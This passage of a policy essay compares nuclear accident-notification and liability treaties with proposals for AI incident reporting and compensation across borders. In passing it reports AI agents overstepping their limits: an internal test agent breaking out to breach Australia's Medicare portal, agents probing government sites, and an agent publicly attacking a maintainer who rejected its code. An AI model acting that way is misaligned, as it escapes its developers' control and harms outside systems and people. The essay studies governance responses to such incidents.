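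### Walton's revival of the idea

Beatrice Walton wants to revive liability without breach and apply it to computer attacks. She begins with North Korea's alleged attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, which destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers. The American government officially blamed North Korea, but Walton finds it hard to say which rule of international law the attack broke. It was too small to count as a use of force and did not clearly amount to unlawful intervention.

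In *Duties Owed* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2017), Walton argues that a state should have to pay for such an attack simply because the attack caused harm. The victim would need to show that the attack caused damage above a certain severity, which could include intangible losses. Walton derives the duty to pay from the custom of preventing and redressing transboundary harm. She expects this duty to appeal to governments because it focuses on repair, and to clarify when a victim may retaliate.

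The legal basis for her argument is disputable. In 2004 some governments insisted that the Commission's principles on compensation did not reflect existing customary law, and states' silence after Chernobyl also weakens her argument. Many cyber operations also lack the physical consequences that the Commission's texts require.

Intent is another difficulty, as Walton recognizes. The Commission designed liability without breach for useful activities that sometimes accidentally cause harm. If a state could hack a film studio and owe only the cost of repairs, the rule might seem to permit attacks as long as the attacker paid for the damage. That damage could also be enormous. NotPetya, malware that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Russia seems unlikely to agree in advance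 to pay that much.

AI accidents don't raise the problem of intent, because nobody means to cause them and developing AI is lawful and useful. In that respect they suit the theory better than the attacks Walton writes about. But those attacks are sponsored by states. To cover a private laboratory's runaway agent, a government would have to pay for a company's conduct, which governments refused to do in the 1980s and 1990s.

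### Do frontier states have more reason to resist?

Industrial states that polluted their neighbors were usually also polluted by others, so a liability rule offered them something in return. A state that develops frontier AI would get less in return, because its AI would harm a typical recipient state far more often than that state's AI would harm it. Its potential liability is also harder to limit, because a popular model can fail in many countries at once, whereas a smelter damages one valley. A government that thinks it is racing a rival will also hesitate to burden its own developers.

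But the space powers faced a similar imbalance in 1972. They could do harm almost anywhere, and most other countries could not harm them in return, yet they accepted unlimited liability. They expected few accidents and wanted other governments to accept their satellites. A frontier state wants ministries and hospitals abroad to buy its companies' AI, which gives recipient states some bargaining power. Each frontier state could also be harmed by other frontier states' AI agents. China, which now has leading AI developers, supported finishing the liability work in 1997, but that position concerned pollution and does not commit it to anything on AI.

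Frontier states can also identify the few companies that build the most capable systems, require them to insure or pay into a fund, and recover much of any compensation the state pays to foreign victims. Governments lacked this advantage when they discussed liability for thousands of factories. It weakens the case against a state promising to pay foreign victims promptly, up to a fixed limit, and then collecting from the developer. Unlimited liability would still be unattractive, because a large enough accident could exhaust the companies, the insurers and the fund together.

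## Would an accident notification treaty work for AI?

Governments argued for 28 years about who should pay for accidents, but after Chernobyl they negotiated a duty to warn one another in four months. They had abandoned a treaty on emergency assistance in the 1960s, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania they began with guidelines because they expected a treaty to take time, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume. On 26 September 1986, the IAEA's General Conference adopted one convention on early notification and another on assistance.

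### What the two conventions require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste facilities, transport and many uses of radioactive isotopes. A state must give notice if an accident has caused, or is likely to cause, a release of radioactive material that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. It may therefore have to give notice before anyone abroad has been harmed. But the treaty sets no numerical threshold for significance, so the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether a release is significant.

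That state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that are or may be affected what happened, when and where. The IAEA passes the notice on to its other members. The state must then promptly supply details that help its neighbours protect themselves, such as the assumed or established cause, the make-up of the release, the weather forecast and the precautions it is taking. It only has to send what it knows at the time, but it must send updates as it learns more. Its neighbours may use the information freely unless it was given in confidence. Every member must also keep a contact point available at all hours.

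The convention does not exempt military reactors, and IAEA lawyers conclude in the joint volume that the five nuclear-weapon states implicitly accepted that it applies to their military facilities. It does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily, and all five have declared that they intend to.

A state that fails to report an accident breaks the treaty but faces no set penalty. Another state can ask for talks and, after a year, go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless either state opted out of those procedures when it joined.

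Under the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a state that needs help may ask any other member for it, even if the accident began abroad. The other state must promptly say whether it can give help, but does not have to provide it. The requesting state directs the work on its territory and repays the helper's costs, unless the helper offers its services free or waives repayment. In deciding whether to charge, the helper must consider where the accident began and the needs of countries without nuclear facilities. The requesting state normally gives up the right to sue the helper for damage done while helping.

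These terms suit a neutral rescuer better than the state where the accident began. If an AI treaty copied them, the United States could bill Australia for the engineers it sent to clean up after an American AI agent. A recipient state should ask for a rule that makes help free when the accident came from the frontier state.

### Fukushima and a cloud nobody claimed

To support the conventions, the IAEA runs an emergency centre around the clock, keeps a register of experts and equipment that states can lend, and holds exercises, such as a two-day one in 2005 that simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavoda plant. The centre responds to radiological events whatever their cause, so a government can call before it knows whether the event was an accident or sabotage.

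After the Fukushima accident, details were harder to get than the first warning. The whole world knew about the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, and Japan declared a nuclear emergency the same day. According to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident, early communication with Japan's contact point was difficult but improved after the agency's head visited Japan and stationed liaison officers in Tokyo. In April 2011 the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of lightly contaminated water into the Pacific, and South Korea complained that it had not been warned. Japan's government maintained that the release would do no significant harm across a border, which would put it below the treaty's threshold.

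In a less cooperative case, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in the autumn of 2017. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex called Mayak. Russia denied that there had been an accident there. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia may not have owed anyone a notice, and no government took the matter to court. The notification system works well between states that want to use it, but it can do little to make an unwilling state report an accident.

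### Why AI is harder

Europe detected the ruthenium without being notified, just as Sweden had detected the Chernobyl release. Monitoring gives a government a reason to admit a large release, because its neighbours will probably detect it. An AI agent that enters a foreign server may leave few traces, and a victim who finds them may not be able to tell whose agent it was. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that for most kinds of AI incident, the developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. The lack of a penalty for failing to notify would therefore matter more in an AI treaty than in the nuclear one.

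AI developers may also learn of an accident late. Nuclear plant operators usually know within minutes that something is wrong, and they have a regulator to call. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law that would have required the company to tell the federal government. A treaty would therefore need to be backed by domestic reporting laws, which few countries have. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, assessed 24 countries as of 31 August and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

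Another problem is that a notice describing how an AI agent got into a server shows other intruders how to get in until the weakness is repaired. News of a radioactive cloud, by contrast, cannot be used to make the cloud worse. The IAEA sends every notice to every member, but doing so would be a mistake for AI. The affected state should get the technical details at once, and so should any state that runs the same software, because it is exposed too. Other states should get only a general warning until the repair is done.

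Developers might object that a notice would reveal what an unreleased model can do, but this objection is weaker because a first notice has to include which systems the agent entered and what it did there, and very little about how the model works. Both 1986 conventions already protect information that a state gives in confidence.

### Separating accidents from routine faults

AI systems fail constantly, and a government that received a notice for every failure would soon stop reading them. Gomez and colleagues propose a sequence of tests for deciding which incidents need an international response:

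1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing laws exclude it, for example because the use was military?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leak, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, governments should act without waiting for harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
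5. What kind of harm has it done, and has the harm reached the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Depending on the answers, governments escalate the incident, send an alert or take no international action. They don't consider whether anyone intended the harm, because officials can rarely tell in the first hours. This is sensible for AI accidents, because having to establish intent first would delay a warning that could help show the harm was unintended.

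Gomez and colleagues tried the tests on ten cases. Five led to escalation, including an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude. Two led to an alert and three to no action. The trial is small, and the team applied its own tests to cases it had chosen. The team acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently.

Under the third test, whether the Medicare breach requires escalation depends on whether an agent that breaks out of a test counts as a loss of control. But Gomez and colleagues classed one of the ten cases under loss of control, and it led only to an alert. In that case, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. An alert would probably have been enough for Australia, which needed information more than an international response. The fourth test would also have grouped the breach with the German and Hugging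 Face cases if all three shared a cause.

According to Gomez and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under the Californian law, even a leak of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. As of April 2026, no binding AI framework required companies to report near misses.

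The nuclear model also fails to cover slow harm. In his commentary on the notification convention, the lawyer Berthold Moser reads "accident" as something that happens suddenly or within a very short time, although several small harms close together may count. A coding model that gradually spreads the same weakness through thousands of firms would not fit this definition. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate of harm and reporting any abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud. They admit that nobody yet has enough data to set the normal rate.

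### How fast, and to whom?

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting law for the United States. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, even if it did no harm. The developer would have to report each incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate containment, examine the system and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

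The definition is attractive because the developer has to say in advance what should not happen. If the developer had claimed that its agents could not break into outside computers, a single break-in would be reportable. But Ortega's proposal covers systems that the public can use, and the agent in the Medicare breach was an internal test model. Ortega notes that developers could also write safety cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to require them.

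Some deadlines for reporting AI incidents already exist, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. Reporting under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. The comparison shows no equivalent set of deadlines for China, but Chinese guidance from September 2025 sorts AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and the country's national emergency plan lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

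The newest promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November 2026. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The commitment is modest, because the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring whether a mechanism for doing so would help. They set no deadline and name no office to receive alerts.

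The list of signatories differs between official versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The version published a day later on Government.nl also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits one company, Sakana AI. The extra countries probably appear because the declaration is open to new endorsements, though that doesn't explain why Sakana AI is missing.

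The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Australia is on neither official list. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

| Rule or proposal | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | State to affected states and the IAEA | "Forthwith" |
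| EU code of practice | Company to EU authorities | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cyber breaches |
| California | Company to public authorities | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York | Company to state authorities | 72 hours |
| Ortega's proposal | Company to a national agency | 24 hours from discovery |
| Paris Call | Companies and governments to one another | None |

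None of the AI rules that set a reporting deadline would have required anyone to tell Australia. They require companies to report to a regulator, and a treaty would have to require the regulator to inform the country where the harm is.

### The Medicare breach under two deadlines

Suppose that a rule had required notice to Australia within 48 hours. The result depends on when the 48 hours begin.

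| | What happened | 48 hours from discovery | 48 hours from occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of notice | 10 September | 13 August | 20 June |
| Days after the break-in | 84 | 56 | 2 |
| Days saved | – | 28 | 82 |
| Could OpenAI have complied? | – | Yes | Only by monitoring its tests much more closely |

If the notification deadline had run from discovery, Australia would have heard four weeks sooner. That would have been too late to stop the agent, but it would have given other intruders four weeks less to find the vulnerability in Services Australia's portal. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability five days after the email, and at the same pace it would have done so by 18 August. Even if officials had again taken nine days to tell the prime minister's office, ministers would have known by 22 August, before Richard Marles met Sam Altman in September.

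OpenAI's reason for waiting was that it wanted to finish its investigation. A rule modelled on the 1986 convention would not have excused the delay, because the convention expects the first message to be incomplete. A treaty notice also would not have gone to an inbox that somebody checked once a day.

A deadline that ran from the time of the accident would have expired 52 days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. OpenAI would have broken the rule, and Australia would still have had no warning. Such a deadline could help only by pushing companies to watch their tests closely enough to meet it.

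Each starting point for the deadline also gives companies a bad incentive. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company can avoid reporting by not searching its logs. If it runs from the break-in itself, a company that finds an old break-in has already missed the deadline and may keep quiet.

A better rule would combine a 48-hour deadline from discovery with a separate duty to check for break-ins. If OpenAI had reviewed its logs every week and found this break-in, it would have known by 25 June and told Australia by 27 June, 75 days earlier than it did. Nobody can read billions of runs, so the company would need software to flag agents that contact outside systems, and the software would miss some. A company that had checked properly would not be at fault for the ones its software missed.

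### The easiest promise to make

A frontier state gives up little by promising to notify others of accidents. It does not have to restrict its developers, admit foreign inspectors to their laboratories or set aside money for victims. It needs a law that makes companies report and a staffed contact office, and it has its own reason to want both, since OpenAI's agents also tried to get into American government sites. It may already owe a warning under the Corfu Channel principle once its officials know of a danger, at least in the view of governments that apply the principle to cyberspace.

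Prompt notice also protects the frontier state from being blamed for an attack. A government that had ordered a break-in could call it an accident after the victim caught it, so a late explanation is weak evidence. That government would have much less reason to report an intrusion the victim had not noticed, so an early notice with logs attached is fairly good evidence that nobody meant any harm.

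A recipient state can partly check whether the frontier state is keeping its promise to report accidents. Whenever it finds a foreign AI agent in its systems, or reads about one in the news, it can see whether it received a notice. It has no similar way to check a promise to take care.

A promise to give notice of accidents exposes the frontier state to legal risk, however, because each notice adds to the record of what it knew. A victim of the next accident could use that record to argue that the accident was foreseeable. The frontier state can reasonably ask for a clause saying that a notice admits no fault, as in the European code. It may also ask that nobody use notices as evidence, but a recipient state should refuse that because the notices may be most of the evidence it ever gets.

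Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. An intelligence agency may want to keep using a weakness that an AI agent has exposed, and a defence ministry will not want to describe its own AI agents to other states. A frontier state would probably insist on leaving out military systems, as nuclear states left out weapons. Yet a state is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack when another country's military agent strays into its network. Voluntary notice, modelled on the declarations about nuclear weapons, may be the most a recipient state can get.

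The absence of the United States and China from the Paris Call is weak evidence that even this promise is hard to obtain, because the declaration also covers testing, safety standards and accountability, and either government may have objected to those. The speed with which governments agreed on the nuclear accident notification convention in 1986 is not a reliable guide to how quickly they would agree on one for AI. They were responding to a disaster that had contaminated much of Europe, and no AI accident has done anything comparable.

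The United States and Australia, as allies, could agree on accident notification between themselves without waiting for a general treaty. Each could name a contact point, and they could agree on what a first message must contain. They could also split the 48 hours, giving the company 24 hours to tell its own government and that government 24 hours to tell the other.

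## Could nuclear-style liability pay for AI accidents?

A warning helps a victim limit the damage, but somebody still has to pay for the damage that remains. The most developed model for this is the treaties on civil nuclear accidents, which make the plant's operator pay and guarantee some of the money in advance. The two main treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960, which is essentially Western European, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which any state can join.

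### One farmer's claim

In *Who Pays?*, Suttenberg imagines a severe accident at a privately owned French nuclear plant that contaminates the Black Forest in Germany. Suppose a dairy farmer there has to pour away a season's milk. France and Germany both belong to the Paris Convention, which governments revised in 2004.

The operator's liability is **strict**, which means the farmer does not have to show that anybody was careless, but still has to show that the accident caused the loss. The explanatory texts in the IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* justify strict liability by the special dangers of nuclear power and the difficulty of proving negligence.

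The victim of a nuclear accident can claim only against the operator, even if a supplier delivered the valve that failed. Because of this **channelling**, the victim doesn't have to work out which of several companies was at fault. It also means that only the operator needs insurance, so insurers can put all their capacity behind one policy. Industry wanted channelling too, because suppliers of fuel and equipment were reluctant to sell to European plants while they might face unlimited claims. According to Tran, Germany and Austria had reservations when governments drafted the convention. One objection to channelling is that a negligent supplier escapes responsibility.

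The operator must carry **insurance** or another financial guarantee, now at least €700 million. Without it, the farmer could win his case but get no money because the company is bankrupt.

He must sue in France, because only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear the claims. If courts in several countries had to divide one limited sum, they might never manage to do it fairly. But this gives French judges a lot of power over German losses. The spoiled milk is plainly damage to property. The revised treaties also cover certain economic losses, the cost of restoring the environment and reasonable preventive measures. Suttenberg points out that they leave the court a lot of discretion. If Germany replaced the topsoil of an entire valley, a French court could find this excessive and refuse part of the bill.

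The farmer has ten years to claim for the milk. If he falls ill, he has thirty years, because cancers can take decades to appear.

The operator's liability may have a cap. If claims exceed €700 million, a supplementary treaty signed in Brussels adds €500 million of French public money and then €300 million from all the treaty's members together. Once that €1.5 billion is spent, the treaties guarantee nothing more, and the farmer may receive only part of his loss. Germany could still try to claim from France under general international law.

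If the farmer wins, courts in the other member states must normally enforce the French judgment without hearing the case again. He could therefore collect from the operator's property in Belgium, for example.

### The amounts and the gaps

Governments reformed the Vienna system in 1997, after Chernobyl showed how little it offered. They also adopted a separate treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which adds an international fund and is open to states outside the Paris and Vienna systems. It took effect in 2015. The IAEA states the amounts in special drawing rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. The dollar figures below use the May 2020 exchange rate.

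| Treaty | Minimum money for one accident | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1963 | $5 million, at the dollar's 1963 value in gold | Operator |
| Vienna, revised 1997 | 300 million SDRs ($411 million) | Operator, with public money if needed |
| Supplementary Compensation, 1997 | The same, plus up to about 300 million SDRs | Fund paid for by member states |
| Paris and Brussels, revised 2004 | €1.5 billion | Operator, host state and all members |

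States with nuclear power contribute more than 90 per cent of the supplementary fund, in proportion to their capacity. Half is reserved for cross-border damage. The full 300 million SDRs would be available only if most nuclear states joined, and many have not.

The 1988 Joint Protocol links the Paris and Vienna systems. If an accident happens in a Vienna state, victims in a Paris state can claim under the Vienna rules, and vice versa, but only if both states have joined the protocol. The United States and Japan belong to the supplementary convention. Russia has joined only the 1963 version of the Vienna Convention, and China has joined none of these treaties.

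The 1997 reform of the Vienna Convention opened compensation to people in countries that have not joined it. A state may exclude victims in a country that has nuclear plants and offers nothing equivalent in return. The revised Paris Convention covers non-members that have no nuclear installations. An AI treaty could likewise cover a recipient state with no frontier developers, without requiring it to join or contribute.

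### What the minimum would have paid

In December 2016 Japan's economy ministry estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion (about $188 billion at the time), including ¥7.9 trillion (about $69 billion) in compensation to victims. The closest comparable figure for Chernobyl is the roughly $18 billion that the Soviet Union had spent at home by 1991, which excludes most of the losses abroad and all later costs. The table shows how much of these costs today's minimum amounts would cover in each case.

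| Money available | Chernobyl, Soviet spending | Fukushima, compensation | Fukushima, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Vienna minimum ($411 million) | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| With a full supplementary fund ($822 million) | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Paris operator's cover (€700 million) | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| All Paris and Brussels money (€1.5 billion) | 9.3% | 2.4% | 0.9% |

The compensation column is the fairest test, because the Fukushima total includes the cost of dismantling the plant, and the treaties do not make an operator pay for damage to its own installation. Even the most generous system would have covered about one-fortieth of the compensation.

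Victims of the Fukushima accident received compensation, although Japan had not yet joined any of the nuclear liability treaties. Japanese law made the plant's owner, Tepco, liable without limit, but the compulsory cover for the site was only ¥120 billion, or 1.5 per cent of the estimated compensation. The government financed most of the rest through a new public body, so victims got the money they were owed sooner than Tepco could have paid it alone. Tepco and other nuclear companies are repaying that body over decades.

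### What the caps buy

The nuclear treaties were a bargain between potential victims and the industry. Victims gave up the chance of unlimited damages in return for guaranteed money and an easier case to prove. The industry accepted liability without fault because the treaties set a known maximum that it could insure. According to the IAEA's texts, this limit was meant to protect an "infant nuclear industry" from excessive burdens.

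The United States had made a similar bargain in 1957. According to Tran, American companies had been reluctant to build reactors because no insurer would cover the worst case. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy as much private insurance as was available, then about $60 million, and added a federal guarantee on top.

Critics say that a liability cap subsidises risk. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but with a $1 billion cap, the operator's expected liability is only $100,000 a year. A safety system that halved the risk for $1 million a year would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, but would save the operator just $50,000 in expected liability. The operator has other reasons to avoid an accident, such as keeping its plant, but its capped liability gives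 it very little reason to buy the system.

The criticism of the liability cap is right, but abolishing the cap would solve only part of the problem. The treaties let a country set a higher limit or, like Japan, no limit. Even then, a company worth $5 billion cannot pay $100 billion, so bankruptcy limits what victims receive. The amount of guaranteed money usually matters more to them than the legal limit.

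AI developers have a weaker case for a liability cap than reactor builders had in the 1950s. They already sell their products around the world without one, so governments do not need to offer a cap to get the industry started. A recipient state could reasonably accept a cap only in exchange for something it lacks now, such as compulsory insurance and liability without fault.

### Who operates an AI agent?

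It is easy to tell which company operates a nuclear plant. The operator would be almost as easy to identify in the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had developed the model and was running the test itself. It is harder to identify the operator when a shipping firm's agent cancels other companies' bookings at a foreign port. One company trained the model, another may have built the agent around it, and the shipping firm gave the agent a task and access to the internet.

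There are good reasons to channel claims to the developer: only a few companies train frontier models, they have more money than most of their customers, and they can fix a fault for everybody at once. But the shipping firm decides what the agent may do, and if it can never be liable, it has less reason to keep the agent away from other people's systems. Tran worries about channelling claims to the firms that use the models, because a start-up in a poor country could not absorb a large loss.

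Tran considers it close to infeasible to decide where liability should fall in such a fragmented industry. That seems too pessimistic for frontier models. Nuclear law channels liability to the operator, who pays even when a supplier's valve caused the accident, so no one has to find the company most at fault. A treaty could likewise make the developer liable regardless of who was at fault, and let it recover money from a careless customer afterwards.

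Open weights are the hardest case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see it. Nuclear law deals with a slightly similar problem when fuel is in transit, by holding the plant that sent the fuel liable for an accident until another operator takes over liability. A person who downloads a model has no licence or insurance, so nobody suitable can take over from the developer. Yet if the developer stayed liable for every copy indefinitely, few companies would publish a capable model.

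Ordinary product liability does not fill these gaps. According to the legal scholar Ramakrishnan, its scope is limited in areas including open-source release and internal deployment. Internal deployment led to the Medicare breach.

### Proof, insurance and lost data

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove causation. A hospital whose booking system fails may find that an AI agent had been inside the system, that the software was years out of date and that an engineer had made a mistake the same week. The developer probably holds the logs that would show what caused the failure. A court could presume that the agent caused it unless the developer shows otherwise, a kind of reform that Tran discusses. A rule from the Vienna Convention could also help. If a nuclear accident and another event together cause damage that nobody can reasonably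 separate, the convention treats all of it as nuclear damage.

Insurers disagree about whether to cover AI losses. Some at Lloyd's of London sell cover for losses from AI errors. WR Berkley, however, has proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG also asked an American regulator for permission to use AI exclusions, though it said it had no immediate plans to apply them.

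Nuclear-style liability may be harder to insure for AI because many AI accidents could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the firms' accidents are independent, it will receive more than twenty claims in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the firms use the same model and any failure affects them all at once, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of 1,000 claims, or $10 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital. Nuclear insurers rarely have this problem, since a reactor accident in France does not cause one in Canada.

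Compulsory insurance also does little if nobody can sue. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance without liability is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they impose on others, because insurers have no reason to charge for harm that never leads to a claim.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it greatly increased the cost of insuring against injury and made AI only slightly safer. The objection is serious when the people at risk are also the customers, because they pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices. It is less convincing when the victim is a hospital abroad that never bought the product.

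The treaties' definition of damage would need more work. It covers harm to people, property and the environment, and some further economic loss if the law of the competent court allows it. Deleted records might count as property in one country but not in another. Copied records remain intact, so it is hard to call them damaged. An AI treaty would have to list data loss, leaks and interrupted services expressly. It would also have to decide who can claim for economic loss, for example whether a port's closure would entitle nearby shops to claim or only the port.

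The nuclear rule on preventive measures would transfer well to AI accidents. Since 1997 the nuclear treaties have let victims recover the cost of reasonable precautions against a "grave and imminent" threat, even if no radiation escapes. Under a similar rule, a health service could recover the cost of disconnecting its hospitals after an AI agent got into one of them. This would be an improvement for victims, because the Trail Smelter tribunal refused to award the cost of investigations and the Soviet Union disputed its neighbours' precautions after Chernobyl.

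### What a foreign victim could recover

With federal legislation on AI moving slowly, lawsuits are one of the main ways for victims in the United States to get redress in the near term (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, although experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Unless a court applied strict liability, a victim would generally have to prove negligence or a defective product. California's 2025 law on frontier AI doesn't change this much. It focuses on reporting risks rather than on liability for harm, and limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025).

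The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the agent incidents have since revived calls for such a law. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a revised directive on defective products will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and counts the destruction of personal data files as damage, but excludes data used for professional purposes. A hospital therefore could not use it to claim for its records, and it would not cover an internal test model like the one in the Medicare breach, which has never gone on sale.

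#### Weil's reforms

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for years that liability should be the main way to govern AI risk. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for three changes to make companies liable for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* sets out his broader framework, which combines strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. It adds punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, for risks nobody can insure.

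The punitive damages are meant to deter harms so large that victims could not collect compensation. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an accident that kills a million people, for which no company or insurer could pay. The law therefore has to act before such a disaster, by penalising smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an agent did $10 million of damage to a port, and the same behaviour had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of the disaster. This would give the developer a reason to prevent it. But judges would have to estimate that probability, and experts would disagree about it by a factor of ten or more.

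A foreign victim could benefit from this framework, since a developer's liability under it does not depend on the victim's nationality. The victim would still need an American court to take the case and apply American law to harm abroad. The compulsory insurance would make a successful claimant more likely to be paid.

#### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, a threshold each state could change. In a summary, the institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when all the relevant choices are hidden inside a few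 laboratories (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves at least one of the following:

- 100 or more deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could claim the whole sum from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously, or use contracts to pass its liability to customers. If it released open weights, it would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm during the first five years after release. The five-year limit is a workable compromise, but the parties could still dispute what was foreseeable, and strict liability is supposed to avoid that kind of dispute.

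The bill exempts companies that merely use a model, but only from liability under the bill itself, so a victim could still sue the careless shipping firm under ordinary law. This channels liability less strictly than nuclear law does and gives customers more reason to be careful.

Foreign victims could probably claim in some cases. The bill lets "any person" who suffers catastrophic harm sue, and it applies if the model was available in the state, even when the harm happened elsewhere. If an agent killed 200 hospital patients in Australia, their families would appear to qualify. If it shut down Australia's hospital network without killing or injuring anyone, victims would have more difficulty, because the bill borrows an American definition of critical infrastructure that covers systems vital to the United States. The bill also covers assets whose loss would seriously harm the state that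 passes it, but an Australian hospital would rarely be one of these. The Medicare breach would fall far below all of the thresholds.

The bill does not cap liability, but it does not require insurance or set up a fund either. Like nuclear liability rules, it would give victims a strong right to compensation. Unlike those rules, it would not guarantee that a developer facing tens of billions in claims could pay.

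#### Tran's international layers

Tran comes closest to the nuclear model, outlining a possible global system that combines strict liability, channelling, pooled compensation funds and risk-sharing between states. In the nuclear model, private insurance pays first, then national funds, and other states help with the largest losses. Tran deliberately stops short of designing an institution, so a foreign victim would have nothing to claim from yet.

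The Covax compensation scheme, one of the paper's precedents, may suit foreign victims better than the nuclear treaties. Covax, the international programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, set up a no-fault scheme for people who suffered serious side effects. They did not have to sue a manufacturer in a distant court or prove that it was at fault. The scheme also covered places with weak courts or none, including conflict zones.

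Tran's main objection is that taxpayers would cover the losses from AI accidents while the companies kept the profits. Vaccines protect the public, whereas AI companies mostly develop their products for profit. One possible answer is to copy the Covax scheme, which raised its money through a small levy on each dose. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $100 million a year. That would pay for a jammed port, or for many clean-ups like the one at Services Australia, but it would take 10,000 years to pay for a $1 trillion power grid failure.

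## Who could bring a claim, where, and for what?

Until governments agree on a compensation scheme for AI accidents, a victim state must use the general rules on claims between states or sue the company in a national court. A claim between states requires a breach by the other state, which is hard to show when a private company built the AI. A breach might be easier to show if, for example, American regulators ignored repeated warnings and an agent running in California then shut down Australian hospitals.

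### Who has standing

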